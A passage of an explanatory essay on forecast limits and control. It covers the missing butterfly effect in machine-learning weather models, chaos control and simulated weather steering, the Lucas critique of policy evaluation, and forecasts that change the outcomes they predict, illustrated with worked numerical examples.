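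All of these starting states were found using the later weather, which a forecaster doesn't have. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting states, but Vonich and Hakim say it remains an open question whether anyone could identify such a state on the day. Their results suggest it would be hard. The average correction over the year strengthened the circulation that lifts air near the equator and lowers it in the subtropics. A forecaster might be able to apply this average without hindsight, but adding it alone reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. The rest of the correction was specific to each date, and the temperature and wind corrections for one day bore little relation to those for a few days later. Windows longer than 14 days also needed adjustments too fine for single-precision numbers, which carry about seven significant digits,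 far more than any weather instrument can measure.

The tuning might also have exploited quirks of GraphCast. To check, Vonich and Hakim fed the 732 tuned states to Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days, where the gain was largest, fell by 21% on average, against 62% in GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting times that GraphCast uses and leaves out some of the adjusted variables. But the researchers accept that the corrections partly improve the starting data and partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults. They also found that the gains did not come from blurring the forecasts, which can lower a squared error without adding information, and that a dozen cases repeated with a different reconstruction of the weather gave similar results.

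### The missing butterfly effect

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast for a month. They conclude that the atmosphere's small scales may be only weakly coupled to its large ones. That inference depends on whether tiny errors behave in GraphCast as they do in the atmosphere.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether six machine-learning models reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors. They started each model five times from states that differed by 0.1% of the normal measurement uncertainty, and did the same with ICON, a physics-based model from Germany. In the highest-resolution version of ICON, the differences, measured as kinetic energy, grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mainly where it was raining, and then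 spread to larger scales. None of the machine-learning models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no rapid early growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but it appeared as noise scattered across the map instead of following the rain. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it vanished when the researchers switched from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, which suggests that rounding errors caused it.

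Selz and Craig also varied the starting error from 100% of the normal uncertainty down to 0.1% and ran the models for 45 days. As the error shrank, ICON's horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, by a stricter threshold than Zhang's. Models without the rapid growth showed no levelling off, as if better data could extend a forecast indefinitely. GraphCast levelled off at 15 to 17 days, but only because of its numerical noise. The test covered the whole globe but used a single starting date in June 2021. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that probabilistic machine-learning models also lack the rapid early growth, although their errors do spread to larger scales.

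The training data are probably the cause of the missing butterfly effect. Selz and Craig point out that ERA5 and similar data differ from the true weather by about a thousand times more than the 0.1% disturbances they used, so a network cannot learn from these data how such small disturbances grow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that the data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They propose that a network learns the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather without the errors those motions cause, which would explain both its accuracy and the missing butterfly effect. In a simplified atmosphere with slow and fast variables, networks that saw only the slow ones forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks that saw everything. Similarly, the one-hour version of Pangu-Weather showed something like the rapid early growth, but its useful skill fell from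 9.3 days to 2.0. Some of that fall may also come from running the one-hour network 24 times to cover a day, since each run adds its own error.

These results weaken Vonich and Hakim's inference about the atmosphere without refuting it. GraphCast's errors double in about a day, so a tiny adjustment can grow more than ten-thousandfold over two weeks. Tuning with hindsight could therefore introduce small changes that grow to match the effect of thunderstorms on the real weather in the second week, even if that effect could not have been predicted from the large-scale weather on the first day. Hakim, Vonich and Snyder (2025), in *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models*, offer a related interpretation, in which the tuned forecast is one of the model's own paths that happens to stay close to the real one. On the other hand, the case for a two-week limit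 rests mostly on physics-based models, because nobody can run a second copy of the real atmosphere with a disturbance of 0.1% of the measurement uncertainty. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreement with a physics-based model does not by itself make a neural network wrong.

Trying to find the long-lasting starting states from observations made before the forecast begins would settle whether those states have any practical use. Another experiment would be to train a network on one long, very detailed simulation. Selz and Craig suggest that the network might then learn the butterfly effect, but they doubt that this is feasible. The network would also be learning to imitate the physics-based model instead of the atmosphere.

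## Steering chaotic systems with small pushes

Sensitivity to small errors spoils long forecasts of a chaotic system, but it also lets a small, well-chosen push have a large effect. Someone who can keep observing and pushing the system may be able to control it for much longer than they can forecast it. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) presents a general method for doing this. The method starts from the fact that chaotic motion typically contains infinitely many unstable cycles. These are repeating paths that the system would follow forever if it started exactly on one, but that it leaves after the slightest disturbance.

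The controller first finds some of these cycles and picks the one with the best results. It then waits, because a chaotic system eventually comes close to every one of its cycles. When the system nears the chosen cycle, the controller slightly changes something it can adjust, such as a voltage or a flow rate, to bring the next state back on course. It repeats these adjustments for as long as the system needs to stay there.

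### A worked example

The logistic map is a one-line rule that biologists have used as a simple model of a population:

next x = r · x · (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and r sets how fast it grows. At r = 3.9 the map is chaotic, and x varies irregularly between about 0.10 and 0.975. The map's simplest unstable cycle is a single value that repeats at every step, x = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.7436.

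Let d be the distance of x from that point, and c a small change in r. Close to the point,

next d ≈ −1.9 · d + 0.1907 · c.

Without control, an error is multiplied by 1.9 at each step and changes sides. The controller can cancel the error by choosing c so that the two terms add to zero, which gives c = 9.97 · d. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) uses the same rule for the logistic map at r = 3.9.

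If the controller may change r by at most 0.05, a little over 1%, the rule works only when x is within 0.005 of the point. When the deviation is 0.005, the controller raises r by 0.05 for one step, and the deviation falls to about 0.0002. The next correction to r is about 0.002. Without control, the same deviation would grow to 0.2 in about six steps.

The controller doesn't change r until x enters that narrow window. If the values of x were evenly spread over their range, x would enter the window about once in 90 steps. A smaller cap narrows the window and lengthens the wait. For Ott and colleagues' two-variable test system, their formula implies that a cap ten times smaller makes the average wait about fifteen times longer, and simulations from 128 random starting points roughly agreed. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the chosen point most of the time, with occasional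 bursts of chaotic wandering that became rarer as the noise got weaker.

The controller can estimate the cycle and the growth of errors around it from past measurements, so it does not need the system's equations. Within the year, an experiment used this method to hold a physical system on two different cycles and switch between them at will. Ott and colleagues point out that chaos is an advantage here, because a chaotic system offers many different cycles to choose from, whereas a small change in a regular system only slightly alters what it already does.

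### Targeting

Later in 1990, Troy Shinbrot, working with Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, described a much faster technique called targeting, in which the controller works out where each permitted push would lead and picks the one that reaches the target. In the logistic map, changing r by up to 0.05 in either direction typically moves the next value by up to about 0.01 either way. This range of reachable values, about 0.02 wide, then grows as errors do, by a factor of about 1.6 per step on average. After about eight steps it covers nearly the whole range of x, so some permitted push leads into the window by then, compared with a wait of ninety steps without targeting.

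The formula for the predictability horizon also gives the time needed to reach a target, with the size of the push in place of the starting error, so even a tiny push reaches a distant target fairly soon. But the controller has to forecast the path for all eight steps. With only one push, it must know the current value of x to about 0.0001. It can use less accurate measurements if it corrects the course along the way.

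NASA engineers steered a spacecraft on the same principle before anyone had set out the theory. ISEE-3, launched in 1978, was studying the solar wind from a position between the Earth and the Sun when they decided to send it to a comet. The path of a light object under the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun can be very sensitive to small changes, so the engineers could use small amounts of the remaining fuel to set up a series of close passes of the Moon. These passes sent the spacecraft through the tail of comet Giacobini–Zinner in September 1985, the first encounter between a spacecraft and a comet.

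### Steering simulated weather

The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to do the same with the weather. *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, a paper on controlling chaos, quotes his motto from about 1950: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." Recent research on the idea has used simulations. Much of it has been done in Japan, where a national programme aims to find ways of reducing heavy rain by 2050.

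Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the circulation in Lorenz's three fluid equations from reversing. A plot of the solutions looks like a butterfly, with one wing for each direction of circulation. One run of the equations stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy measurements of this run, every eight time steps, and used them to make three slightly different forecasts. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller pushed the simulated nature at each of the next seven steps. It chose the direction of the pushes by comparing a forecast that crossed with one that did not.

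With forecasts covering about four loops of a wing and pushes of size 0.05, the circulation never reversed in 39 of 40 experiments, each lasting more than a hundred loops. The pushes were less than 4% of the typical measurement error and about a sixth of the uncertainty in the controller's estimate of the state. The centres of the two wings are about 17 units apart in the variable X, more than 300 times the size of a single push. The controller has to keep pushing whenever a forecast shows a crossing to the other wing.

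Stronger pushes helped only up to a point. The success rate was 2 in 40 with pushes of 0.02, 39 in 40 with 0.03, and 21 in 40 with 0.5. When the controller reacted to a false alarm, large pushes did harm and small ones did not. A reversal takes about 2.3 loops to develop, and control almost always failed when the forecasts covered less than 2.5 loops. Chaos control therefore still needs a forecast, but one far shorter than the whole run.

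Other methods have given similar results. Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, kept a solution of the same equations on one wing with pushes of comparable size. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, avoided extreme values in a larger model, using incomplete and imperfect measurements.

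In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) simulated an idealised tropical cyclone on a grid with 5-kilometre spacing. Every hour for three days, a controller made 100 one-hour forecasts and chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. The aim was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. Five of the six versions of the controller weakened the storm, but the one that acted on the smallest area failed. The researchers estimate that an intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean.

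The push was substantial, removing about half a gram of water vapour per kilogram of air, which corresponds to cutting evaporation from the sea below by 25 to 50%. The controller also had measurements at every second grid point, and its forecasting model was identical to the one used to simulate nature. Sawada and colleagues say they are not proposing a practical method.

### Why local control runs out of time

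A tiny push to the atmosphere has a large effect only after the predictable period has ended, so nobody can foresee what a single push will do. In *A duality principle for chaotic systems* (2026), Miyoshi proposes to keep pushing the atmosphere towards a chosen simulation in which the disaster does not happen. Weather centres already do the reverse, repeatedly correcting a simulation with observations so that it follows the real atmosphere. The correspondence between the two methods has puzzling exceptions. For example, Miyoshi notes in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect* (2026) that pushing only the variable Z controls Lorenz's equations, even though measuring only Z is not enough to track them.

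Forecasters can correct a simulation everywhere, but nobody can push the whole atmosphere. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, calculated how long control can last if the controller acts only in one region. Errors keep flowing in from outside, and the time before they overwhelm the controller is roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln[(γ + λ) · E_in ÷ (b · E_out)].

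λ is the rate at which errors grow outside the region, γ is the rate at which the controller shrinks them inside, and b is the strength of the outside influence. E_in and E_out are the starting differences between the real and chosen paths inside and outside the region. Stronger control has a logarithmic effect, as better measurements do in the horizon formula. When γ is already much larger than λ, making γ ten times larger adds only about 2.3 Lyapunov times.

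Sawada tested steering on a simulated chaotic surface, using 100 pairs of real and target paths. Pushes across the whole surface could bring the two paths together, but pushes confined to the target region, 1/256 of the area, worked only briefly before errors from outside the region overwhelmed them. How long they worked varied widely between pairs, even with identical equipment. They tended to work longest when the target path differed from the natural one mainly inside the region. Sawada concludes that a weather controller would have to keep switching to new target paths, because it could not hold the atmosphere to one chosen in advance.

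Another obstacle is computing the pushes in time. Researchers reporting to JST, Japan's science and technology agency, note that an intervention must be effective, need no more energy than people can supply, and be ready in the short time between the forecast of heavy rain and its arrival. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses machine-learning weather models to design interventions with less computing time. But a model that does not reproduce the butterfly effect, like those Selz and Craig tested, could badly misjudge what a tiny push will do.

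### What the controller has to get right

Controlling even a one-variable system like the logistic map can require precise measurements. If each reading of x may be wrong by up to e, the control rule can leave x off target by up to 1.9e, and the next reading can then be off target by up to 2.9e. To keep the readings within the 0.005 window, e must be no more than about 0.0017, or roughly 0.2% of the range of x.

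If the controller applies the same rule to a reading that is one step old, errors grow by a factor of about 2.6 per step, faster than with no control. The controller can instead use the old reading to estimate the current value, but any error in the reading is then multiplied by 1.9 for each step of delay.

Control can succeed even if the strength of the controller's response is quite wrong. Any multiplier between about 4.7 and 15.2 will reduce small errors, although 9.97 does so fastest. The position of the target has to be known much more precisely. If r itself drifts by 0.03, less than 1%, and the rule isn't updated, x falls outside the window after every correction and control breaks down. A controller therefore needs a model that is accurate near the target and kept up to date, but the model doesn't have to cover the rest of the system.

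### Consequences for a reviewer

Suppose the city's ten-year traffic plan used a controller of this kind for its signals. That part of the plan would be closed-loop, so the council would review a rule instead of a list of signal timings. For the logistic map, the rule is to measure x, set r to 3.9 + 9.97(x − 0.7436) if x is within 0.005 of 0.7436, and otherwise leave r at 3.9. A reviewer can check this rule in minutes, and then ask how accurate the traffic sensors are, how old their readings are, and what the controller does when a sensor fails.

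The cap on the controller's actions also needs checking, because a small cap does not guarantee a small effect. If a fault left r stuck at 3.85, the lowest permitted value, x would eventually cycle through three narrow bands near 0.15, 0.49 and 0.96, and never return to 0.74. A change in r of just over 1% would therefore alter even the long-run averages.

Knowing that an action will alter the distant future doesn't help a reviewer tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, because in a chaotic atmosphere even a passing lorry changes next month's weather. A controller's push, unlike the lorry's, is chosen to produce a particular effect, so the reviewer needs to know what that effect is and what else the push will change. Miyoshi and Sun warn that even in Lorenz's model, the chosen wing of the attractor may be undesirable in some respects, and that any real use would require people to consider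 every potential side effect first.

A reviewer can ask for a test like Miyoshi and Sun's, in which the controller tries to steer a simulated nature that it cannot see, and count the failures. The test is more convincing if the simulated nature uses a different model from the controller's. A single real-world trial would show much less. In 1961, researchers observed weaker winds near the centre of a tropical cyclone after an aircraft had seeded it with silver iodide. The US Project STORMFURY continued such experiments until 1981 without confirming a robust effect, and nobody could observe how a seeded storm would have developed without the seeding.

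RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Miyoshi works, suggests in *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) that his framework could also apply to ecosystems and economies. The controller's local model would then describe animals or people, who may change their behaviour in response to the control.

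## The Lucas critique of policy evaluation

A controller steering a fluid can assume that the fluid will keep obeying the same equations, but people may notice what a controller is doing and respond differently. Economists confronted this problem in the 1970s, when governments were using large statistical models to choose taxes, spending and interest rates. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that such models could forecast the next few quarters well and still give no useful information about the effects of a different policy. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique, although Lucas credited earlier economists with most of it.

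### The argument

The models he criticised had the form

next y = F(y, x, θ, e)

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output and prices. The variable x represents outside forces, including government policy, and e represents random shocks. F is the form of the equations, and θ is a set of numbers that the analyst estimates from past records, such as the share of an extra pound of income that households spend. To evaluate a plan, the analyst enters the planned values of x and calculates y. The result is meaningful only if θ stays the same when x follows a new pattern.

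Lucas explained why it generally won't. The numbers in θ summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A household that gets a pay rise decides how much to spend by guessing whether the rise will last, and it learned to make such guesses under the old policy. If a new policy changes how incomes change over time, the sensible guess changes, and so does the share of the rise that the household spends. An analyst who keeps θ fixed therefore assumes that people's expectations don't adjust to the new policy.

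Lucas replaced the list of planned values with a rule:

x = G(y, λ, n)

next y = F(y, x, θ(λ), e)

Here λ stands for the settings of the rule, not the Lyapunov exponent. One setting might be how far the central bank raises interest rates for each extra point of inflation. Random departures from the rule are written as n. A new policy is a new λ, which changes x. It also changes θ, because people adjust their decisions to the new rule. The standard method counted only the change in x.

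A good record of short-term forecasts doesn't show that a model's parameters, θ, are fixed. Lucas pointed out that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and shifted them whenever recent forecasts had erred in one direction, so they were in effect tracking a moving θ. If θ takes a small random step every quarter, a regularly updated model can forecast the next quarter accurately even though its estimates of a policy's long-run effects have infinite variance.

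### Household spending and tax credits

Lucas first applied the argument to household spending. In the theory he used, households spend a fixed share of their long-run average income, which they estimate from past income, giving recent years more weight. An analyst will find a stable equation linking their spending to past income. If the government then announces a permanent extra £1,000 a year for everyone, households that spend 90% of their long-run income will raise their spending by £900 at once. The fitted equation treats the first payment as probably temporary. With plausible invented weights, it forecasts an increase of about £300 in the first year and £600 in the third. The forecast eventually catches up, but Lucas showed that if the payment grows every year, the forecast generally stays wrong by a fixed proportion.

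His second example was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits assuming each one was permanent, but governments trying to stimulate a weak economy offer them temporarily so that firms will buy sooner. If a machine costs £100 and loses 15% of its value a year, and the cost of capital is 14%, using the machine for a year costs £29. A permanent 10% credit cuts its price to £90 and the yearly cost to £26.10, a saving of £2.90 a year.

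Suppose instead that the credit lasts one year at a time and returns, on average, after five years without it. A firm that buys during the credit pays £90, or £102.60 with the cost of capital, and a year later owns a machine worth £85 at full price, so the year costs it £17.60. A firm that buys without the credit faces a one in five chance that next year's credit will reduce the value of its machine, which raises its expected cost to £30.70. The difference is £13.10, about 4.5 times the £2.90 that the standard method would use. Lucas calculated the same ratio, and a ratio of about 7 for a credit that switches on and off every year. He thought the ratios would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust, but still large. He also doubted that anyone could accurately assess the actual credit of 1962, because it was new and nobody knew what rule firms believed the government was following.

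### The Phillips curve

Lucas's third example was the most important politically. Historical records showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship that economists call the Phillips curve. Many models implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that it could not. A simple version of their view is

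unemployment = natural rate − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

where the natural rate is the level to which unemployment returns when people's expectations are correct. Suppose it is 5%, and that inflation has varied around 2% for decades, so people expect 2%. An analyst who plots the records finds a line:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The line fits well, and it implies that raising inflation from 2% to 6% will cut unemployment from 5% to 3%. But the 6 in the equation is the natural rate of 5 plus half of the 2% inflation people expect. Once they expect 6% inflation, the 6 becomes 8, the line moves up by two points, and unemployment returns to 5%.

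How long the gain lasts depends on how people learn. If their expectations close half of the remaining gap each year, the government gets these results:

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment forecast by the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 3% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 6% | 5.5% | 3% | 4.75% |

Added up over the years, the fall in unemployment approaches the equivalent of four percentage points for one year. If the government later returns inflation to 2% and people learn at the same speed, unemployment jumps to 7%, and the total rise over the following years cancels the earlier gain. If the government announces the higher inflation in advance and people believe it, unemployment doesn't fall even in the first year.

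A one-year trial would mislead a reviewer here, because the fitted line is exactly right in the first year. Lucas noted that the models of his day had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the later shift in the curve.

In his own version, which concerns output, the slope of the line also depends on policy. Sellers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They respond in proportion to the share of price variation that usually comes from their own market, which is

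(variance of prices between markets) ÷ (variance of prices between markets + variance of the general price level)

If the two variances are equal, the share is a half. If policy makes the variance of the general price level nine times the other, the share falls to a tenth, and the same surprise inflation raises output by only a fifth as much. So a government that uses erratic inflation to stimulate the economy weakens the stimulus.

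### Models built on preferences and technology

Many economists responded by building models from "deep" parameters, which describe people's preferences and the available technology. Examples are how much households value spending now over spending later, and how much a firm can produce with a given machine. The analyst calculates what people with those preferences would decide under the new rule, instead of assuming they will decide as before. In the Phillips example, the analyst works out expected inflation from the policy instead of leaving it as an unstated part of the number 6.

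Deep parameters may shift too. Lucas accepted that technological change makes production relationships drift. Preferences might also respond to policy, as when people who took the bus because of a charge come to prefer it. Estrella and Fuhrer's *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (2003) treats the stability of these parameters as something to test. An earlier version of the study rejected stability for a model in which people look far ahead, and other researchers rejected it for an investment equation and for a model of a whole optimising economy. In a 2012 post on his blog Noahpinion, *The Lucas Critique and Hard Money*, the economist Noah Smith argued that economists decide by consensus, without evidence, which parts of a model count as immune to policy. A reviewer should therefore ask for stability tests even when a planner's model starts from individual choices.

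### How much it matters in practice

Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was attacking, mostly replied on practical grounds. According to Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, they rejected it as a general principle and used econometric studies to argue that it had little relevance to their work. The early evidence seemed to favour them. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined all the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence confirming the critique. The usual test, which they illustrated with the demand for money in the United Kingdom, is for super exogeneity, which requires an equation's parameters to stay the same when the behaviour of the policy variables changes. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), a review of the empirical literature,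 found no remaining support for the critique after discounting studies with questionable models.

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which policy changes had substantial effects of the kind Lucas described, and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect them in small samples. Macroeconomists have only small samples, so many failures to find the effect are weak evidence about its size.

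Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked whether the effect would be large enough to notice after the policy changes that the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, had made. He simulated economies in which people look ahead, know the bank's rule and recognise a new one immediately. Each simulation covered 60 years, with the rule changing halfway through. He based the rules on published estimates of the Federal Reserve's behaviour before and after about 1980. He then fitted a model that ignores expectations to the simulated data and tested whether its coefficients had changed. The test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. Across 18 combinations of economy, rule change and equation, with 5,000 simulations of each, the median detection rate was 6% and the highest was 15.8%.

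The coefficients in Rudebusch's simulations moved little, so a weak test does not fully explain his result. They moved more when he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, and the highest detection rate rose to 45%. Two of the three early rules raised interest rates by less than one point for each extra point of inflation. This made the simulated economies unstable, so he strengthened those rules. On one interpretation of the 1970s, the Federal Reserve followed a rule with a similarly weak response to inflation, then abandoned it when inflation got out of control. The simulations could not include this important kind of change, and Rudebusch cautioned against relying on such models for rules outside past experience.

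### Interventions too modest to change expectations

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, proposed a test that policymakers could use to judge in advance whether an action will change people's expectations. In their simulated economy, the central bank switches at random between a regime in which money grows by about 3% a year and one in which it grows by about 13%. The public sees how fast money grows but not which regime is in force, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An adviser has only a linear model that assumes the slow-growth regime will continue.

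In one experiment, the bank added a small surprise to money growth every month for four years, each two-thirds of the usual size. The public's confidence that it was still in the slow regime fell from 98% to 4%. The adviser's model forecast a lasting rise in output, but the change in beliefs cancelled nearly all of it by the end. In another experiment, the bank delivered the same total in only four very large monthly surprises. The public briefly concluded that the regime had changed and then reverted, and after four years the effect of the changed beliefs on output was about a twentieth as large as in the first experiment. A long series of small surprises in one direction can therefore invalidate a model more thoroughly than a few large ones.

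Whether surprises shifted beliefs also depended on how the regimes differed. With regimes based on US data, where money grew by 6.4% or 9.4% a year, the small monthly surprises raised prices by 19% and output by 4% but did not shift beliefs at all.

The test divides an action's forecast effect by the typical size of the effects that policy surprises have had over the same period. A result near 2 or higher is a warning. In the experiment with small monthly surprises, the result for output was 3.45. The test can give false alarms, as it did for prices after the four large surprises, and it can miss a problem if the public already doubts that the current regime will last. Leeper and Zha applied it to a model of the US economy and found that many actions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this standard, yet large enough to matter to its decisions. Harrison (2014), at the Bank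 of England, recommended the same approach for simulations of announcements about future interest rates.

Suppose the city council already varies its parking charges a little from year to year. It can probably use its records to forecast the effect of another small change. Ten small increases in a row might be harder to forecast than one steep increase during a two-week festival, because drivers would start to expect more increases and some would sell their cars.

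### Counterfactuals from past surprises

The effects of some rule changes may be predictable from evidence gathered entirely under the old rule. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, showed this for a broad family of linearised models, in which effects scale with their causes and can be added together. People in these models respond to the path they expect policy to follow, whatever rule produces it. The analyst needs to know how the economy responds to surprise changes in current policy and to news of future changes. The analyst can then combine past surprises and announcements to reproduce the path the new rule would create, and add up the measured responses to predict the rule's effects.

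The council would need evidence of how traffic responded to unexpected changes in a charge and to announcements of changes one, two or three years ahead. It could use those responses to estimate the effect of a rule that links the charge to traffic speeds, because the rule would produce an expected path of charges.

This method answers the Lucas critique only under the model's assumptions. The effects of a large reform may not be proportional to its size. The method also fails where the rule changes how people interpret what they see, as in Lucas's example of sellers who respond less to price changes when the general price level is erratic. Few governments have made enough separate announcements at different lead times to supply all the evidence the method needs, so McKay and Wolf also suggest ways to work with less.

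### Machine-learning forecasters

A machine-learning model trained on past records has the same problem as older statistical models. It can represent F more flexibly, but more data from years with the same policy rule can't show how θ would change under a different one. Data from many countries and periods help more because they cover different rules. Lucas thought economists could estimate θ(λ) from past data if the public understood the rules. The model can then make reasonable forecasts for rules similar to those that some government has tried.

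A language model is also trained on text about incentives and past policies, so it might predict, as Friedman and Phelps did, that people will come to expect 6% inflation. This is an advantage over a fitted line, but the model's forecasts of how quickly people will learn still need testing, and forecasting well under the old rule doesn't test them. Similarly, neural networks forecast the weather accurately for years before researchers found that they mishandle tiny disturbances. Simulating people is another way to estimate their reactions, but the simulated people's behaviour needs the same testing. Lucas thought no conceivable model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policy decisions, because an outside observer cannot know how people will interpret them.

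### What a reviewer can rely on

Past data are a reasonable guide to a small change within an existing rule, especially if similar changes have happened before and the new one won't continue in the same direction for years. They are a much weaker guide to a new rule, so in that case a reviewer should ask where else a similar rule has operated and which of the forecast's parameters depend on people's expectations.

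The reviewer can also ask the planner to redo the forecast assuming that everyone affected understands the plan. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take those citizens "into their confidence". In the Phillips example, the whole gain in employment disappears under this assumption. If part of the forecast benefit of the council's congestion charge also depends on drivers being surprised by every increase, the council should not count on that part lasting for ten years.

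## Forecasts and financial models that change what they describe

The Lucas critique concerns people who adjust to a new policy rule. People also react to forecasts when no rule has changed, and their reactions can make a forecast wrong or make it come true. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail may cause it to fail. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether anyone can accurately forecast the behaviour of people who read the forecast.

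### Holmes and Moriarty

In his 1928 thesis, the Viennese economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

Morgenstern's best-known illustration comes from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty on a train from London to Dover that stops at Canterbury, and Moriarty is following on another train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But if Moriarty works that out, he will stop at Canterbury, and Holmes should stay on the train. Any prediction of where Holmes will get off gives him a reason to choose the other station once he learns that Moriarty believes it.

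Business forecasts can also fail because people act on them. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, the economist Ludwig von Mises imagined people hearing in May that a boom would last for months and not end in a crash before December. They would try to sell before December, so the boom would end sooner. Changing the predicted date to November wouldn't help, because people would then sell in October.

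Morgenstern later wrote a book on game theory with John von Neumann, in which they gave each outcome of the chase a value for Moriarty. Catching Holmes is worth 100, missing him at Canterbury is worth 0, and losing him at Dover, where he can escape to the Continent, is worth −50. Moriarty does best by going to Dover with a probability of 60%. His average result is then 40 whether Holmes goes to Dover (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50) or gets off at Canterbury (0.4 × 100). Holmes does best by going to Dover with a probability of 40%, so the two men meet 48% of the time. If Holmes read a forecast of which station Moriarty would choose, he would go to the other one, and Moriarty would then have reason to change his plan. A forecast of the odds can stay accurate after publication because Holmes gains nothing by learning them.

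### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

Two papers in 1954 argued that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied forecasts of a market price, and Herbert Simon studied election polls. Both papers dealt with crowds, whose reaction usually changes gradually as the forecast changes.

Suppose a candidate wins a share 0.3 + 0.4p of the vote when a pollster forecasts that she will win a share p. Without a poll, voters expect her to get 40%, so she gets 46%. If the pollster works this out and publishes 46%, she gets 48.4%. If the pollster publishes 48.4% instead, she gets 49.36%. The only forecast that comes true is 50%, since 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

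Let R(p) be the outcome when a forecaster publishes the forecast p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. For a vote share, which must lie between 0 and 1, at least one fixed point exists if R is continuous. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so R(p) − p must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

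A correct forecast exists whichever way people react to it, provided the reaction has no jumps. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe voters who move towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) and others who move towards the trailing one (the underdog effect). They note that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

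Finding the correct forecast is harder because, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters in the example give equal weight to the poll and their own guess of 40%, the correct forecast is 47.5% instead of 50%. A pollster who misjudges how much the public trusts the poll will therefore publish the wrong number, even with perfect knowledge of the public's politics.

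Correcting a forecast after each miss works in the election example because each error is only 0.4 times the last, but it can fail when people react more strongly. Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a high price, and the harvest price in pounds per tonne is 500 − 1.5 × the forecast. A forecast of 200 would be correct. An agency that starts with 220 sees a price of 170. If it forecasts 170 the next year, the price is 245, and if it then forecasts 245, the price is 132.5.

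Perdomo showed that an algorithm can learn to make valid forecasts by publishing them, observing what happens and adjusting, without knowing R in advance and even if R has jumps. The resulting forecasts are calibrated, so that, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But the algorithm needs many separate cases that react in the same way, such as patients or school pupils. For the simplest requirement, that forecasts match outcomes on average, his bound guarantees an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence after about 25,000 forecasts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a city approves its ten-year plan only once, which gives it a single case to learn from.

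### Opponents and jumps

Someone who wants to prove the forecast wrong creates a jump in R, the function that relates the forecast to the outcome. The chance that Holmes goes to Dover is zero if the forecast is Dover and one if the forecast is Canterbury.

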